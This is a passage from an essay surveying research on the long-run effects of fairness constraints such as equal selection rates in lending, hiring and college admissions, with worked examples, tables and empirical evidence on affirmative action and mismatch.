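The simulation also showed that a bank can satisfy a criterion in every period and still violate it over all periods combined. Suppose that in the first year a bank accepts 50% of the people in each group who would repay, and in the second year 90%. If group A has 100 such people in the first year and 300 in the second, the bank accepts 80% of them over the two years. If group B has 300 and then 100, the bank accepts 60%. Selection rates can also be equal in each year but unequal overall if the groups' shares of applicants change from year to year.

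*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such results depend on the simulation's settings. It simulated lending to Black and white applicants under 768 combinations of settings, again with FICO data. A repayment raised the applicant's credit score by 8 to 20 points, a default lowered it by 16 to 40, and the bank's loss ratio ranged from 3 to 10. On average, the gap in selection rates between the groups grew by 3.2 percentage points over a simulation.

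The bank's policy was the most important setting. Whether it maximised profit or enforced equality of opportunity explained about 76% of the variation in how much the difference in selection rates grew, while the size of the default penalty explained only 1.4% on its own. In She and colleagues' regression, the difference grew about 2.5 percentage points less under profit maximisation, a consistent but not huge effect.

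This supports the earlier simulation less than it may seem to, because the three studies share many assumptions. She and colleagues took their lending policies from D'Amour and colleagues and their data from the same source as Liu and colleagues. They did not check the simulation against real lending, and their main measure was the difference in selection rates, which describes the bank's decisions, not whether people repay.

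*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a simulator in which borrowers who repay become wealthier and borrowers who default lose nothing. A lender trained to satisfy equality of opportunity ended with a wealth gap between men and women of about 1,087, compared with 1,181 for a lender that only maximised profit. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Lending too much can't lower anyone's wealth in this simulator, and the constraint doesn't widen the gap, but it does little to narrow it. Training lenders on the wealth gap itself gave better results.

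*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) compared models with and without a fairness constraint over several lending cycles. The constraint narrowed the gap in approval rates, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved under either model, and the gap in scores persisted.

Giving a group more loans therefore does not necessarily make its members more likely to repay, whether over one round or many. Lending too much also remains harmful over many rounds, but only where a default leaves the borrower worse off. Equality of opportunity widened the outcome gap over a hundred rounds, although it had seemed safe in the FICO experiment because it caused no decline in one round. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that, under similar lending dynamics, a lender's accuracy can improve because borrowers' scores have fallen, so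 a lender cannot judge its effect on borrowers from its own accuracy.

None of these multi-round comparisons enforced equal selection rates. Equal selection rates did bring the groups together in Williams and Kolter's model, where refused applicants drift towards a common baseline instead of keeping their old scores. They also led to more lending than equality of opportunity in the FICO experiment, but that doesn't show they would do even worse over many rounds. Their long-run effect on lending may depend less on what happens to borrowers than on how quickly people without a loan recover from a bad credit history or lose the benefit of a good one.

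## Hiring: how equal hiring rates affect the decision to gain skills

In the lending models, people change after the bank makes its decision. But people also prepare for decisions in advance, and how hard they prepare depends on what they expect to gain. Economists studied this effect in hiring long before computer scientists studied independence. They asked whether an employer's low opinion of a group can discourage its members from gaining skills, and whether forcing employers to hire from every group at the same rate would correct this.

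Employers who can't observe a worker's skill directly may judge the worker partly by the group's average, which economists call statistical discrimination. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) credits a 1973 paper by Kenneth Arrow with the idea that these averages could differ even if the groups started out identical, because employers' beliefs affect who finds it worthwhile to train. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) turned this idea into a precise model and added a rule requiring equal selection rates. In the model, the rule removes the difference between the groups in some cases but preserves or worsens it in others.

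### How a low opinion can confirm itself

Employers in the model fill two kinds of job, an ordinary one that anyone can do and a better-paid one that only trained workers do well. Everyone wants the better-paid job. Training costs some people more than others, but the costs are distributed the same way in both groups.

Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The employer can't see whether a worker has trained, only the worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test score or an interview rating, that tends to be higher for trained workers. The employer gives the better job to everyone whose signal is above a certain standard.

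That standard depends on what the employer believes about the group. A good interview is more convincing from someone whose group is mostly trained, so employers set a lower standard for a group they think well of and a higher one for a group they think badly of. Workers, for their part, train if the cost is below

value of the better job × (chance of getting it if trained − chance if untrained).

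A belief is self-confirming if it leads employers to set a standard at which exactly the expected share of the group trains. There can be several such beliefs, so employers may expect few trained workers in one group and many in the other and be right about both, even though the groups differ only because employers expect different things of them. Coate and Loury call the lower expectation a negative stereotype. It is wasteful, since workers and employers would both do better if the group with fewer trained workers reached the other group's equilibrium.

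No single employer can break the stereotype, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. A firm that relaxed its standard alone would get the same applicants as before. This suggests that a rule imposed on all employers could achieve something that voluntary changes by individual firms could not.

### Standards that are too high or too low

Suppose that signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for untrained workers and on 1 for trained workers. If the hiring standard is *s*, training raises a worker's chance of getting the better job by

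Φ(*s*) − Φ(*s* − 1),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Standard *s* | Chance if trained | Chance if untrained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| −1 | 98% | 84% | 14 points |

Training is hardly worthwhile at a standard of 2, because even trained workers usually fail, or at −1, because untrained workers usually succeed. These two standards discourage training equally. The incentive to train is strongest at 0.5, halfway between the averages for trained and untrained workers.

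To see what employers would do, suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each group train in any case, 40 train only if it raises their chance of the better job by at least 25 points, and 20 never train. Suppose also that an untrained worker in the better job costs the employer twice what a trained one earns. If the employer believes that a share π of a group is trained, its most profitable standard is

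*s* = 0.5 + ln[2(1 − π)/π].

If employers believe 80% of group A is trained, they set a standard of −0.19. Training then raises the chance of selection by 31 points, and 80% train. If they believe only 40% of group B is trained, they set a standard of 1.60. Training then raises the chance of selection by only 22 points, and 40% train. Employers are right about both groups, and the outcome gap is 40 points. They select 82% of group A and 14% of group B.

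### What the equal-rates rule does

Suppose employers must select the same share of both groups. If group B is a small part of the workforce, employers lose least by leaving the standard for group A alone and lowering the one for B. Employers who still think 40% of B is trained must lower B's standard to −0.64 to select 82% of the group. At that standard, training raises a worker's chance of being selected by 21 percentage points, one point less than before. The same 40% train, which again confirms the employers' belief.

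The rule succeeds when mistakes on the job cost more. The table repeats the calculation for a job in which an untrained worker costs the employer four times what a trained worker earns it.

| Cost of a bad hire | Group and rule | Standard | Selection rate | Gain from training | Share that trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | A | −0.19 | 82% | 31 points | 80% |
| 2 times | B, no rule | 1.60 | 14% | 22 points | 40% |
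| 2 times | B, equal rates | −0.64 | 82% | 21 points | 40% |
| 4 times | A | 0.50 | 61% | 38 points | 80% |
| 4 times | B, no rule | 2.29 | 5% | 9 points | 40% |
| 4 times | B, equal rates at first | 0.06 | 61% | 35 points | rises to 80% |

In the job with costlier mistakes, employers are strict with group A as well, so matching A's selection rate doesn't lower B's standard much. Training becomes worthwhile for another 40% of group B. Once employers notice, they use a standard of 0.50 for both groups and would select at equal rates even without the rule. The rule could then lapse and the gap would stay closed, which is the lasting success that supporters of the feedback argument hope for.

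Coate and Loury call the failed case a patronizing equilibrium. Employers comply by lowering the hiring standard for group B so far that its members have little reason to train. If the rule lapsed, employers would go back to the old standard and B would lose the jobs it had gained, so the rule has to be permanent.

They also give a general condition under which the rule works. Raising a standard directly reduces the share of a group that gets the job, but it may also lead more people to train, which increases that share. If the direct effect is stronger at every possible standard, only one standard can produce any given selection rate. Equal rates then imply equal standards, which imply equal training. As a rough guide, this holds when the signal is only weakly related to training, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even at the best possible standard. The condition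 is sufficient but not necessary. My example doesn't meet it, since standards of −0.19 and −0.64 both lead to a selection rate of 82%, but the rule still works in the job with costlier mistakes.

Coate and Loury prove that if the condition fails in the range of low standards and group B is small enough, there is always a range of job values and hiring costs for which a patronizing equilibrium exists. Group size mattered in the same way in Liu and colleagues' lending model.

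If group B were nearly the whole workforce instead, employers would comply by raising the standard for A. In the case where mistakes cost employers less, they would raise it to about 1.94, where training adds only 15 points, and half of the people in A who used to train would no longer do so. Both groups would end up 40% trained, which closes the gap without helping anyone in group B. Coate and Loury note in a footnote that the rule may end the stereotype by lowering employers' opinion of the favoured group.

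### When the gap widens

The rule can also leave group B less skilled than before. In Coate and Loury's example, a test result can be pass, fail or unclear. Suppose trained workers pass 70% of the time, untrained workers fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 0.7, training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a good hire earns two-thirds of what a bad one loses.

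An employer facing these numbers hires people with unclear results only if it believes that at least half of their group is trained. It believes this about group A, so training raises an A worker's chance of being hired from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.56 to the worker, and 56% of A trains. The employer doesn't believe it about group B, so training raises a B worker's chance from 0% to 70%. That increase is worth 0.49, and 49% of B trains.

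Suppose group A makes up 95% of the workforce. If employers must select both groups at equal rates, there is only one stable equilibrium, which employers and workers reach if they keep adjusting to each other. In it, employers accept everyone in group B with an unclear result and about 21% of those who fail. B's selection rate rises from 34% to 65%, the same as A's, but the share of B that trains falls from 49% to 44%, and the outcome gap grows from 7 points to 12.

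So far the groups have started out identical. If training is harder for group B, for instance because its schools are worse, a small step towards equal selection rates can widen the skills gap even without any stereotype. Coate and Loury show that this happens when both groups' hiring standards are below the level that gives the strongest incentive to train. The step lowers B's standard and raises A's, so B trains less and A trains more. If both standards start above that level, the same step narrows the gap. I think the model's most useful practical lesson is that the effect on skills depends on how selective the job was to begin with, which makes equal selection rates look more promising for jobs that most applicants don't get.

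Paying workers in group B a bonus for getting the better job avoids the problem. The bonus makes training more attractive whatever standard employers set, and a government could phase it out once employers had changed their minds. Paying employers to select from group B doesn't have this advantage, because employers respond by lowering the standard, as they do under a quota. But if employers currently select nobody from group B, the bonus for workers has no effect, because none of them expect to receive it. Coate and Loury think that equal selection rates may then be the only way to make progress.

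### The case that intervention works

*An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action* (Foster and Vohra, 1992) used a similar set-up to argue for intervention. Employers choose whom to hire, workers choose whether to train, and the two classes of workers are alike except for their labels. In one equilibrium employers discriminate, and in another they don't. The discriminatory equilibrium is Pareto inferior, so moving to the other would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

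This is a good reason to want to leave the discriminatory equilibrium, but it doesn't show that equal selection rates will lead to the better one. Coate and Loury's model also has a better equilibrium, and in the patronizing case the rule doesn't lead to it.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, obtain lasting equality while restricting employers only at the point of entry. Workers start in a temporary labour market, such as internships or first jobs, and then move into a permanent one. Firms must select from both groups at equal rates in the temporary market but may hire whomever they like in the permanent one, where they choose people with good work records.

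Equal hiring rates affect training through group reputation, which is the share of a group's members who have recently done well in skilled jobs. A better reputation makes training easier for the next generation. Equal selection rates at entry guarantee the disadvantaged group its share of first jobs. Some of its members do well in them, which raises the group's reputation and leads more of its younger members to train. Hu and Chen conclude that the groups' reputations converge and that the rule gradually becomes unnecessary. Without the rule, firms that apply one standard to everyone can leave the groups unequal indefinitely, because that standard is harder to reach for people in the group with the worse reputation.

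Several assumptions make this possible:

- Both groups have the same distribution of ability.
- The disadvantaged group's higher training costs come from its reputation, so they disappear as its reputation improves. In Coate and Loury's case of unequal schools, the extra cost remains whatever employers do.
- Firms in the temporary market can see how much each applicant has invested in training, although they can't see whether the investment worked. Nobody gets in by luck without investing, so a lower standard can't make it pointless to train, as it can in Coate and Loury's model.
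- Anyone who misses the temporary market is permanently excluded from skilled jobs, which makes entry unusually important.

The proof also requires that reputation have a limited effect on training. Suppose that a 10-point lead in the share of trained workers produces a 5-point lead in good results at work. The gap closes if that 5-point lead gives the next generation less than a 10-point lead in training, and grows if it gives them more. Hu and Chen prove that the step from training to results shrinks differences, but they state without proof that the step from reputation back to training doesn't enlarge them. Their result therefore depends on how strongly a group's past success affects the next generation's training, which is an empirical question.

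Liu and colleagues saw a resemblance between this proposal and Foster and Vohra's argument. Hu and Chen claim somewhat more, since they show that a better equilibrium exists and also describe a path to it. They also show that the equal outcome can make some workers better off and none worse off, but only while firms want more skilled workers than they can find.

### Wages that respond to the rule

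In Coate and Loury's model, the better job pays everyone who gets it the same wage. Fang and Moro consider this a weakness, because a quota changes how profitable it is to hire people from each group. Moro and Norman (1999) let employers compete on wages in *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy* and found that employers can still treat the groups differently in equilibrium under a quota.

In the flexible-wage version that Fang and Moro describe, employers pay workers in the better job according to their signals. An untrained worker who gets that job under a quota can expect low pay, so training remains worthwhile even when the standard is low, and the quota directly strengthens group B's incentive to train. But the quota also puts B workers with weak signals into the better job at low pay, and competition then holds down B's pay in the ordinary job to match. If too few B workers respond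 by training, the quota can leave group B worse off.

The groups' interests can also conflict in this model. When more people in group A train, skilled labour becomes less scarce, so group B has less to gain from training. Group A may therefore benefit from group B being behind, whereas in Coate and Loury's model it would lose nothing if B caught up. Fang and Moro conclude from the literature that unequal outcomes usually remain possible under a quota, and that policies designed to rule them out tend to depend on special assumptions.

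### Equal error rates as an alternative

The obvious way to give both groups the same reason to train is to apply the same standard to both. In the example where a bad hire costs twice what a good one earns, holding group B to A's standard of −0.19 would raise B's gain from training to 31 points. Another 40% of B would then train, which would equalize selection rates. Enforcing equal selection rates directly left that gain at 21 points.

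Coate and Loury considered this option and set it aside because a regulator would need all the information the employer had, including impressions from an interview. This objection is strong when managers make the decisions, but it seems weaker when a program makes them, if the regulator can inspect the program and its inputs.

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, make a general case for a common standard. Their main example is crime, but they say the model also applies to lending and employment. People decide whether to commit a crime, a court sees a noisy signal of what they did, and the court convicts anyone whose signal is above a threshold. The groups differ in their access to alternatives to crime, such as legal work. The deterrent is the difference between the chance of conviction if guilty and the chance if innocent, which has the same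 form as the gain from training. With the bell curves used above, a threshold of 0.5 deters crime most.

The signal depends only on what a person did, so the conviction threshold that minimises crime is the same for both groups. Using that threshold equalises error rates among the innocent and among the guilty, as equalised odds requires. A court that wanted to be as accurate as possible would instead convict more readily in the group where crime is more common. Knowing the group's crime rate helps the court guess correctly, but nobody can change that rate by behaving well, so using it only weakens the incentive to obey the law.

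Jung and colleagues don't include equal selection rates among the rules they compare, but their argument counts against equalising those rates. If the groups behave differently at the best threshold, equalising selection rates moves at least one group away from it. A profit-maximising employer, however, may have set B's standard far too high to begin with. Equal selection rates can then bring that standard closer to the best one, as they did in the job with costlier mistakes.

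Equal error rates can also fail to close the gap. They give both groups the strongest incentive that any rule can provide, but a group with worse alternatives will still commit more crime, and a group with higher training costs will still train less. Jung and colleagues also study rules that force the crime rates themselves to be equal. When signals are equally informative about both groups, the only way to do this at the lowest possible crime rate is to weaken deterrence in the group with less crime until its crime rate rises to match the other group's. The exception is when signals are sufficiently more informative about the group with more crime.

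The result also requires that people respond rationally to the rule, that the court observes both groups at the same rate, and that the same behaviour produces the same signals in either group. Jung and colleagues think the last two conditions will rarely hold exactly. When these conditions fail, they suggest looking at the observations that feed the system before imposing a fairness constraint on it.

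### Evidence on incentives

In these models, the effect on skills depends on how people respond to a changed standard, and the response could go either way. The response may also vary within a group. *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Cotton, Hickman and Price) models competition for college places or jobs among people who differ in many ways. Suppose that some members of group B would have an average signal of 0 without training and others an average of 1.5, and that training adds 1 to either. If the standard falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain from training rises from 14 to 38 percentage points for the weaker candidates and falls from 38 to 14 for the stronger ones, so the group's average gain could stay the same even though both changed.

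Fang and Moro report a case from Malaysia that may show incentives getting weaker. From 1970, the New Economic Policy effectively reserved relatively well-paid public-sector jobs for Malays. Malays made no significant economic progress relative to the Chinese, and the wage gap between the two groups, which had been narrowing, seems to have stopped narrowing or even widened. Hanming Fang and Peter Norman explained this with a model in which public jobs pay skilled and unskilled workers the same, so a good chance of getting one reduces the return on training. The explanation is plausible, but they built the model to fit this case, so the case can't also be used to test it. Reserving jobs for one group is also a much stronger preference than requiring equal selection rates.

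Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested Coate and Loury's predictions in a laboratory experiment. In theory, the good outcome, in which the stereotype disappears and both groups end up equally represented, and the patronizing outcome were equally plausible. The experiment easily reproduced most features of the good outcome, but behaviour diverged from the predicted patronizing equilibrium. This is some evidence that the patronizing outcome is harder to reach than the theory implies, but it is weaker evidence about real labour markets, where training takes years and workers have to guess what standard they will face. Records from US employers and universities that changed their selection rules come closer to those conditions, though they rarely include people's reasons for training or not training.

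## Admissions: reaching equal rates by accepting fewer or accepting more

If a college selects 60% of one group and 40% of another, it can equalise the rates by lowering the first or raising the second. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, worked out the long-term effects of each choice when every round of admissions affects the next cohort of applicants. The college in their model knows exactly who is qualified, whereas Coate and Loury's employers saw only a noisy signal of who had trained. Because the college doesn't misjudge who is qualified, equal selection rates can close the outcome gap only by changing how many people are qualified in later cohorts.

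### How one cohort affects the next

The college gains a fixed amount from each qualified student and loses a fixed amount on each unqualified one. It has no limit on places, so when unconstrained it admits every qualified applicant and nobody else.

Each new cohort inherits its group's last qualification rate as a starting point, and its members then respond to how the college treated the group. Some people who would have been qualified let their preparation slide, and some who wouldn't have been qualified catch up. If π is the group's qualification rate, then

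next π = π × *f*₁ + (1 − π) × *f*₀.

Here *f*₁ is the share of potentially qualified people who become qualified, and *f*₀ is the share of the others who become qualified. If *f*₁ is 0.9 and *f*₀ is 0.1, a group at 40% moves to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%, and a group at 60% moves to 58%.

*f*₁ and *f*₀ can be almost any smooth functions of two numbers: the share of the group that is qualified and admitted, and the share that is unqualified and admitted. Each function must be the same for both groups. The model therefore covers many possible responses, but it doesn't determine whether admitting more people encourages or discourages the next cohort.

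A policy achieves what Mouzannar and colleagues call social equality if the difference between the two groups' qualification rates approaches zero from every starting point. The definition doesn't specify what rate the groups should converge to. It also assumes there is no random variation. Pokharel and colleagues found that random variation keeps separating groups even after they reach parity, so in their model equality holds only on average.

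Mouzannar and colleagues acknowledge that a group's rate might change only because different people apply, but when they discuss equality, they assume that the group itself changes.

### Two ways to comply

Suppose again that 60 of every 100 applicants in group A are qualified and 40 of every 100 in group B are qualified. The college can satisfy independence in two ways.

| | Under-acceptance | Over-acceptance |
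|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants admitted from A | 40 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Qualified applicants admitted from B | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants admitted from B | 0 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Selection rate in both groups | 40% | 60% |

Under-acceptance turns away a third of A's qualified applicants. Over-acceptance admits a third of B's unqualified ones. Raising the common rate by one point brings in more qualified students from A and more unqualified students from B, so the college prefers over-acceptance if

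A's share of applicants × gain from a qualified student > B's share × loss on an unqualified student.

Suppose an unqualified student costs the college twice what a qualified one brings in. If A makes up 80% of applicants, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the college over-accepts. If the groups are the same size, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1, so it under-accepts. The comparison is the same at every acceptance rate between 40% and 60%, so no rate in between is more profitable than both 40% and 60%. The size of the gap between those two rates doesn't affect which one is more profitable.

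Whenever the college loses more from a mistake than it gains from a success, and the disadvantaged group makes up at least half of the applicants, the college will equalize acceptance rates by rejecting qualified people from the other group. A different aim could prevent this. In their lending model, Valdrighi and colleagues show that putting more weight on a "Rawlsian" aim, which prioritizes the worst-off group, never lowers any group's acceptance rate, while putting more weight on shrinking the gap can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group.

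### Accepting fewer closes the gap, sometimes at a lower level

Under-acceptance treats the two groups identically in the respects that matter to the next cohort. In both, the college admits 40 qualified people out of every 100 and nobody unqualified. The same *f*₁ and *f*₀ then apply to both groups, and subtracting one update equation from the other gives

new gap = old gap × (*f*₁ − *f*₀).

With 0.9 and 0.1, the gap shrinks by a fifth each round.

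Theorem 1 assumes that, under the unconstrained policy, any two qualification rates move closer together by at least some fixed proportion each round, so the groups would become equal anyway. Under-acceptance then also leads to equality if the college uses it throughout, but the college earns no more in any period than it would have without the constraint, and usually earns less.

Mouzannar and colleagues think it more realistic that the groups would not converge by themselves. Suppose that, without any constraint, the qualified share of a group rises to 70% if it starts above half and falls to 30% if it starts below half. Group A would then go from 60% to 70%, and group B from 40% to 30%.

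Theorem 3 says that under-acceptance brings the groups together even here. It allows any finite number of stable levels like the 30% and 70% in the example, and it needs three assumptions:

- Small disturbances around each stable level die out at a guaranteed speed.
- At any given selection rates, people who were potentially qualified are at least as likely to end up qualified as people who weren't. Mouzannar and colleagues call this status quo bias.
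- Group B doesn't start exactly on a boundary between two levels, such as the 50% in the example.

The college treats B just as it would have without the constraint, so B still falls to 30% qualified. A falls to the same level because the college now admits A at B's rate. Out of every hundred people in group A, forty who would have been qualified no longer are, and nobody in group B has gained anything. Theorem 4 shows that under-acceptance never gives the college more long-run profit per round than the unconstrained policy, because the population it equalises is no more qualified and may be less so. I would not count this as a success for independence, although the outcome gap is zero.

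### Accepting more can close the gap or keep it open

Over-acceptance does not change how the college treats group A, so in the same example A rises to 70%. If B catches up, both groups end at 70%. Theorem 4 shows more generally that, under the assumptions of Theorem 3, *if* over-acceptance leads to equality, the population ends up at least as qualified as under the unconstrained policy, and the college earns at least as much per round in the long run.

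B is much less certain to catch up than with under-acceptance. The college admits 60 of every 100 people in each group, but all 60 from A are qualified and only 40 from B are, so the two groups' next cohorts respond to different admissions outcomes. Mouzannar and colleagues found no general condition on the unconstrained dynamics that guarantees equality in this case, and the constraint can even prevent equality that would have arisen without it.

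An invented example shows both possibilities. Without a constraint, *f*₁ is 0.9 and *f*₀ is 0.1, so both groups drift to 50%. In the first version, admitting unqualified people helps the next cohort. For every 10% of a group that is unqualified and admitted, *f*₀ rises by 0.08, perhaps because younger people see someone like themselves at college. In the second version, admitting unqualified people harms the next cohort. For every 10%, *f*₁ falls by 0.06, perhaps because people who could have qualified see less need to work for it.

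| Round | A, in every case | B, unconstrained | B, over-acceptance helps | B, over-acceptance harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 37% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 54% | 34% |
| 5 | 53% | 47% | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 51% | 49% | 51% | 31% |
| Long run | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |

In the last column, the college selects both groups at equal rates forever, and a sixth of B's members are unqualified students whom it admits only to meet this constraint. These students keep the group's qualification rate down. If the college dropped the constraint, the gap would close.

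### When the college gets its money back

In the helpful version, the gap almost disappears within five rounds with the constraint but takes more than ten without it. Theorem 2 is about whether, in cases like this where both policies lead to equality, faster convergence can benefit the college enough to outweigh the harm to it from admitting unqualified students.

For an unconstrained college, each point of gap means one fewer qualified applicant per hundred in group B, and so a lost gain. For a college that over-accepts, it means the same lost gain plus one unqualified student. Over-acceptance therefore pays in the long run if

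(gain + loss) × total gap over time with the constraint < gain × total gap over time without it.

If an unqualified student costs the college twice what a qualified one earns it, the college comes out ahead only if the total gap is less than a third as large. In the helpful version it is 31% as large, so the college comes out slightly ahead. When group A makes up 80% of applicants, the college's profit falls by 14% in the first round, and it takes about twelve rounds to break even. A college that looks only one year ahead, as Mouzannar and colleagues assume, would never choose this on its own.

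Their theorem states the condition in terms of the speeds at which the gap closes. The printed condition is stricter than necessary because it includes the size of group B, which cancels out of the comparison. In this example, it would require the gap to close eleven times as fast. The proof also holds only if the speed it assigns to the unconstrained policy is the actual speed, not just a lower limit. Neither slip affects the main point that a constraint can raise an institution's total profit if it speeds up convergence enough.

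### A fine instead of a strict rule

*Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) extends the model to include a regulator who fines the institution for unequal selection rates. It also allows more than two levels of qualification, which matters because an institution trying to reduce its fine will start with the applicants who cost it least.

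In their example, applicants are worth −2, −1 or +2 to the institution, and selection makes −1 applicants more likely to fall to −2. Groups A and B are the same size, and initially 60% of A and 40% of B are worth selecting. Without a fine, the gap closes by itself. A small fine changes nothing, because the institution loses less by paying it than by selecting anyone unqualified. A large fine produces equal selection rates in every round. A medium fine is the worst, because it leads the institution to select B's −1 applicants, whom selection harms, and the gap then grows and never closes.

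A high enough fine can force complete equality if it is proportional to the gap, but not if it is proportional to the square of the gap, because then the last small difference incurs almost no fine.

Montaseri and Gohari also show that, under two conditions, the groups are equally qualified at the only equilibrium, whatever the fine. The conditions are that people move up or down one level of qualification at a time, and that being selected never makes a step up less likely or a step down more likely. Montaseri and Gohari did not prove that the groups always reach this equilibrium, but the groups did reach it in all 100 simulations that started from the grades of US law students. When Montaseri and Gohari dropped these conditions and drew the effects of selection at random, the gap in selection rates ended larger than it began in 7 of 20 simulations. These simulations used real grades but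 invented effects of selection, so 7 in 20 is not an estimate of how often the gap would grow at an actual law school.

### Whether admission harms less prepared students

All these results depend on how admission affects people whom the unconstrained policy would have rejected. Education researchers have argued about this for decades. According to the mismatch hypothesis, students who arrive much less prepared than their classmates learn less than they would have at a less selective institution, because teachers pitch their lessons at the middle of the class. Mouzannar and colleagues suggest that both sides of the debate could be right, depending on whether over-acceptance leads to equality.

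*Mismatch and Bar Passage* (Sander and Steinbuch, 2020) offers some of the most direct evidence for the hypothesis. It uses records from two selective law schools in California and a less selective one in Arkansas to compare students with similar scores on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The table gives the share who passed the bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, on their first attempt.

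| LSAT score | Most selective school | Second school | Arkansas school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150–152 | 22% of 9 | 51% of 37 | 79% of 149 |
| 153–155 | 39% of 18 | 71% of 76 | 79% of 165 |
| 156–158 | 67% of 27 | 79% of 179 | 86% of 99 |
| 159–161 | 88% of 60 | 85% of 305 | 87% of 68 |

Students with low scores did worse at the more selective schools, and the difference disappeared among those with higher scores, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 22% is two students out of nine, and the Arkansas graduates took a different state's exam. Comparing only the two Californian schools avoids the problem of different exams, but the numbers at the more selective one are still small. Sander and Steinbuch also found that, after controlling for LSAT score and distance from classmates, students at the most selective school did best, so a selective school seems to have had benefits that offset part of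 the harm. According to the ABA Journal, Sander has estimated that mismatch accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap in bar passage between Black and white graduates, but three schools without random assignment are weak evidence for so large an estimate.

In *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System*, Xiang and Rubin (2015) reached the opposite conclusion using national data from the 1990s. They simulated moving the admissions advantage from Black students to students from poor families, which would have sent many Black students to less selective law schools. They found no statistically significant change in graduation or bar passage for any group. Sander and Steinbuch object that the data on family background were unreliable, and that Xiang and Rubin couldn't measure how far individual students trailed their classmates.

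The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a US legal blog, analyzed law school admissions since the Supreme Court restricted racial preferences in 2023. The median gap between Black students and their white and Asian classmates on an index of academic credentials fell from over 90 points to under 40. In an excerpt on TaxProf Blog, Sander and his co-author Henry Kim predict that Black students' chances of passing the bar are already improving as a result. The bar results may provide a better test than another reanalysis of old data, because Sander and Kim made their prediction before those results were in.

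The evidence from undergraduate admissions mostly goes against mismatch. California's Proposition 209 ended affirmative action at the state's public universities from 1998, and *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) followed applicants to whichever college they attended. Black and Hispanic applicants moved to less selective colleges, which should have helped them if mismatch had been doing serious damage. But among those with the weakest grades and test scores, the share who earned a degree fell by 4.3 percentage points relative to comparable white and Asian applicants. Average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by 5% across all Black and Hispanic applicants, but this was due to lower wages among Hispanic applicants, with no average fall for Black applicants.

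*Affirmative action and university fit* reported that, after the same ban, minority graduation rates within the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points. It attributed 18% of that rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. Bleemer argues that earlier studies of the ban struggled to separate its effect from changes in who applied and enrolled. His approach seems better suited to this question, since a university's graduation rate can rise simply because the students most likely to drop out now go elsewhere. IZA World of Labor's *Long run effects of affirmative action bans*, which compares US states with and without bans, found lower earnings among Hispanic and Black women after the bans. It also found some evidence of higher earnings and employment among Black men, which is consistent with mismatch.

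Outside the United States, researchers have studied students who were much further behind. *The Direct and Spillover Effects of Large-scale Affirmative Action* (2023) found that, at an elite university in Rio de Janeiro, students barely admitted through affirmative action graduated at similar rates to those barely admitted through the general route, despite admission scores 1.5 standard deviations lower. Attending the university also raised the affirmative action students' early earnings, though the gain seems to have shrunk later.

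Chile's PACE policy provides evidence for both sides. It guarantees places at selective colleges to students in the top 15% of disadvantaged high schools, and the government randomly chose which schools joined in 2016. Carlana, Miglino and Tincani (2024), in *How Far Can Inclusion Go?*, estimate that the policy will raise the annual earnings of the top students at these schools by 3.9% 11 to 15 years after they leave school, and that all of the gain will go to women. Among students who only just qualified, the guarantee increased the share who earned a selective degree by 5.5 percentage points, but it also increased the share who enrolled and then dropped out by 6.5 points (12.7 points among men). These students earned 10% less over the first five years, partly because some studied instead of working, and the long-run estimates are too uncertain to show whether they will eventually earn more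 or less. The harm was concentrated among students who had been overconfident about graduating.

This pattern fits neither side's general claim, since the same offer can help most of a group and harm the people at its margin. The effect on people at the margin matters most for over-acceptance. The college in the model has no reason to prefer any of B's unqualified applicants over the others, because it loses the same amount on each, but a real college could choose those closest to being ready.

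Nearly all of this research follows the people who were admitted, whereas *f*₁ and *f*₀ describe the *next* cohort. Tincani, Kosse and Miglino (2026), in *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions*, come closer to measuring the next cohort. They surveyed students at the Chilean schools before they applied, and found that the guarantee lowered effort and achievement by 0.1 standard deviations, including among students with little chance of finishing in the top 15%. First-year enrolment at selective colleges rose by 3 percentage points, but after five years the share who had stayed enrolled or graduated was up by only 1.5 points. The guarantee still did more good than harm by that measure, but it made the next applicants slightly less prepared.

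Tincani and colleagues then used a model fitted to these results to simulate more generous guarantees. In the simulations, extending the guarantee beyond the top 15% added more dropouts than students on course to graduate. A requirement of equal selection rates sets no such limit, so a college that meets it by accepting more applicants has to go further down its list when the gap between the groups is larger.

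## Groups that respond differently to the same decision

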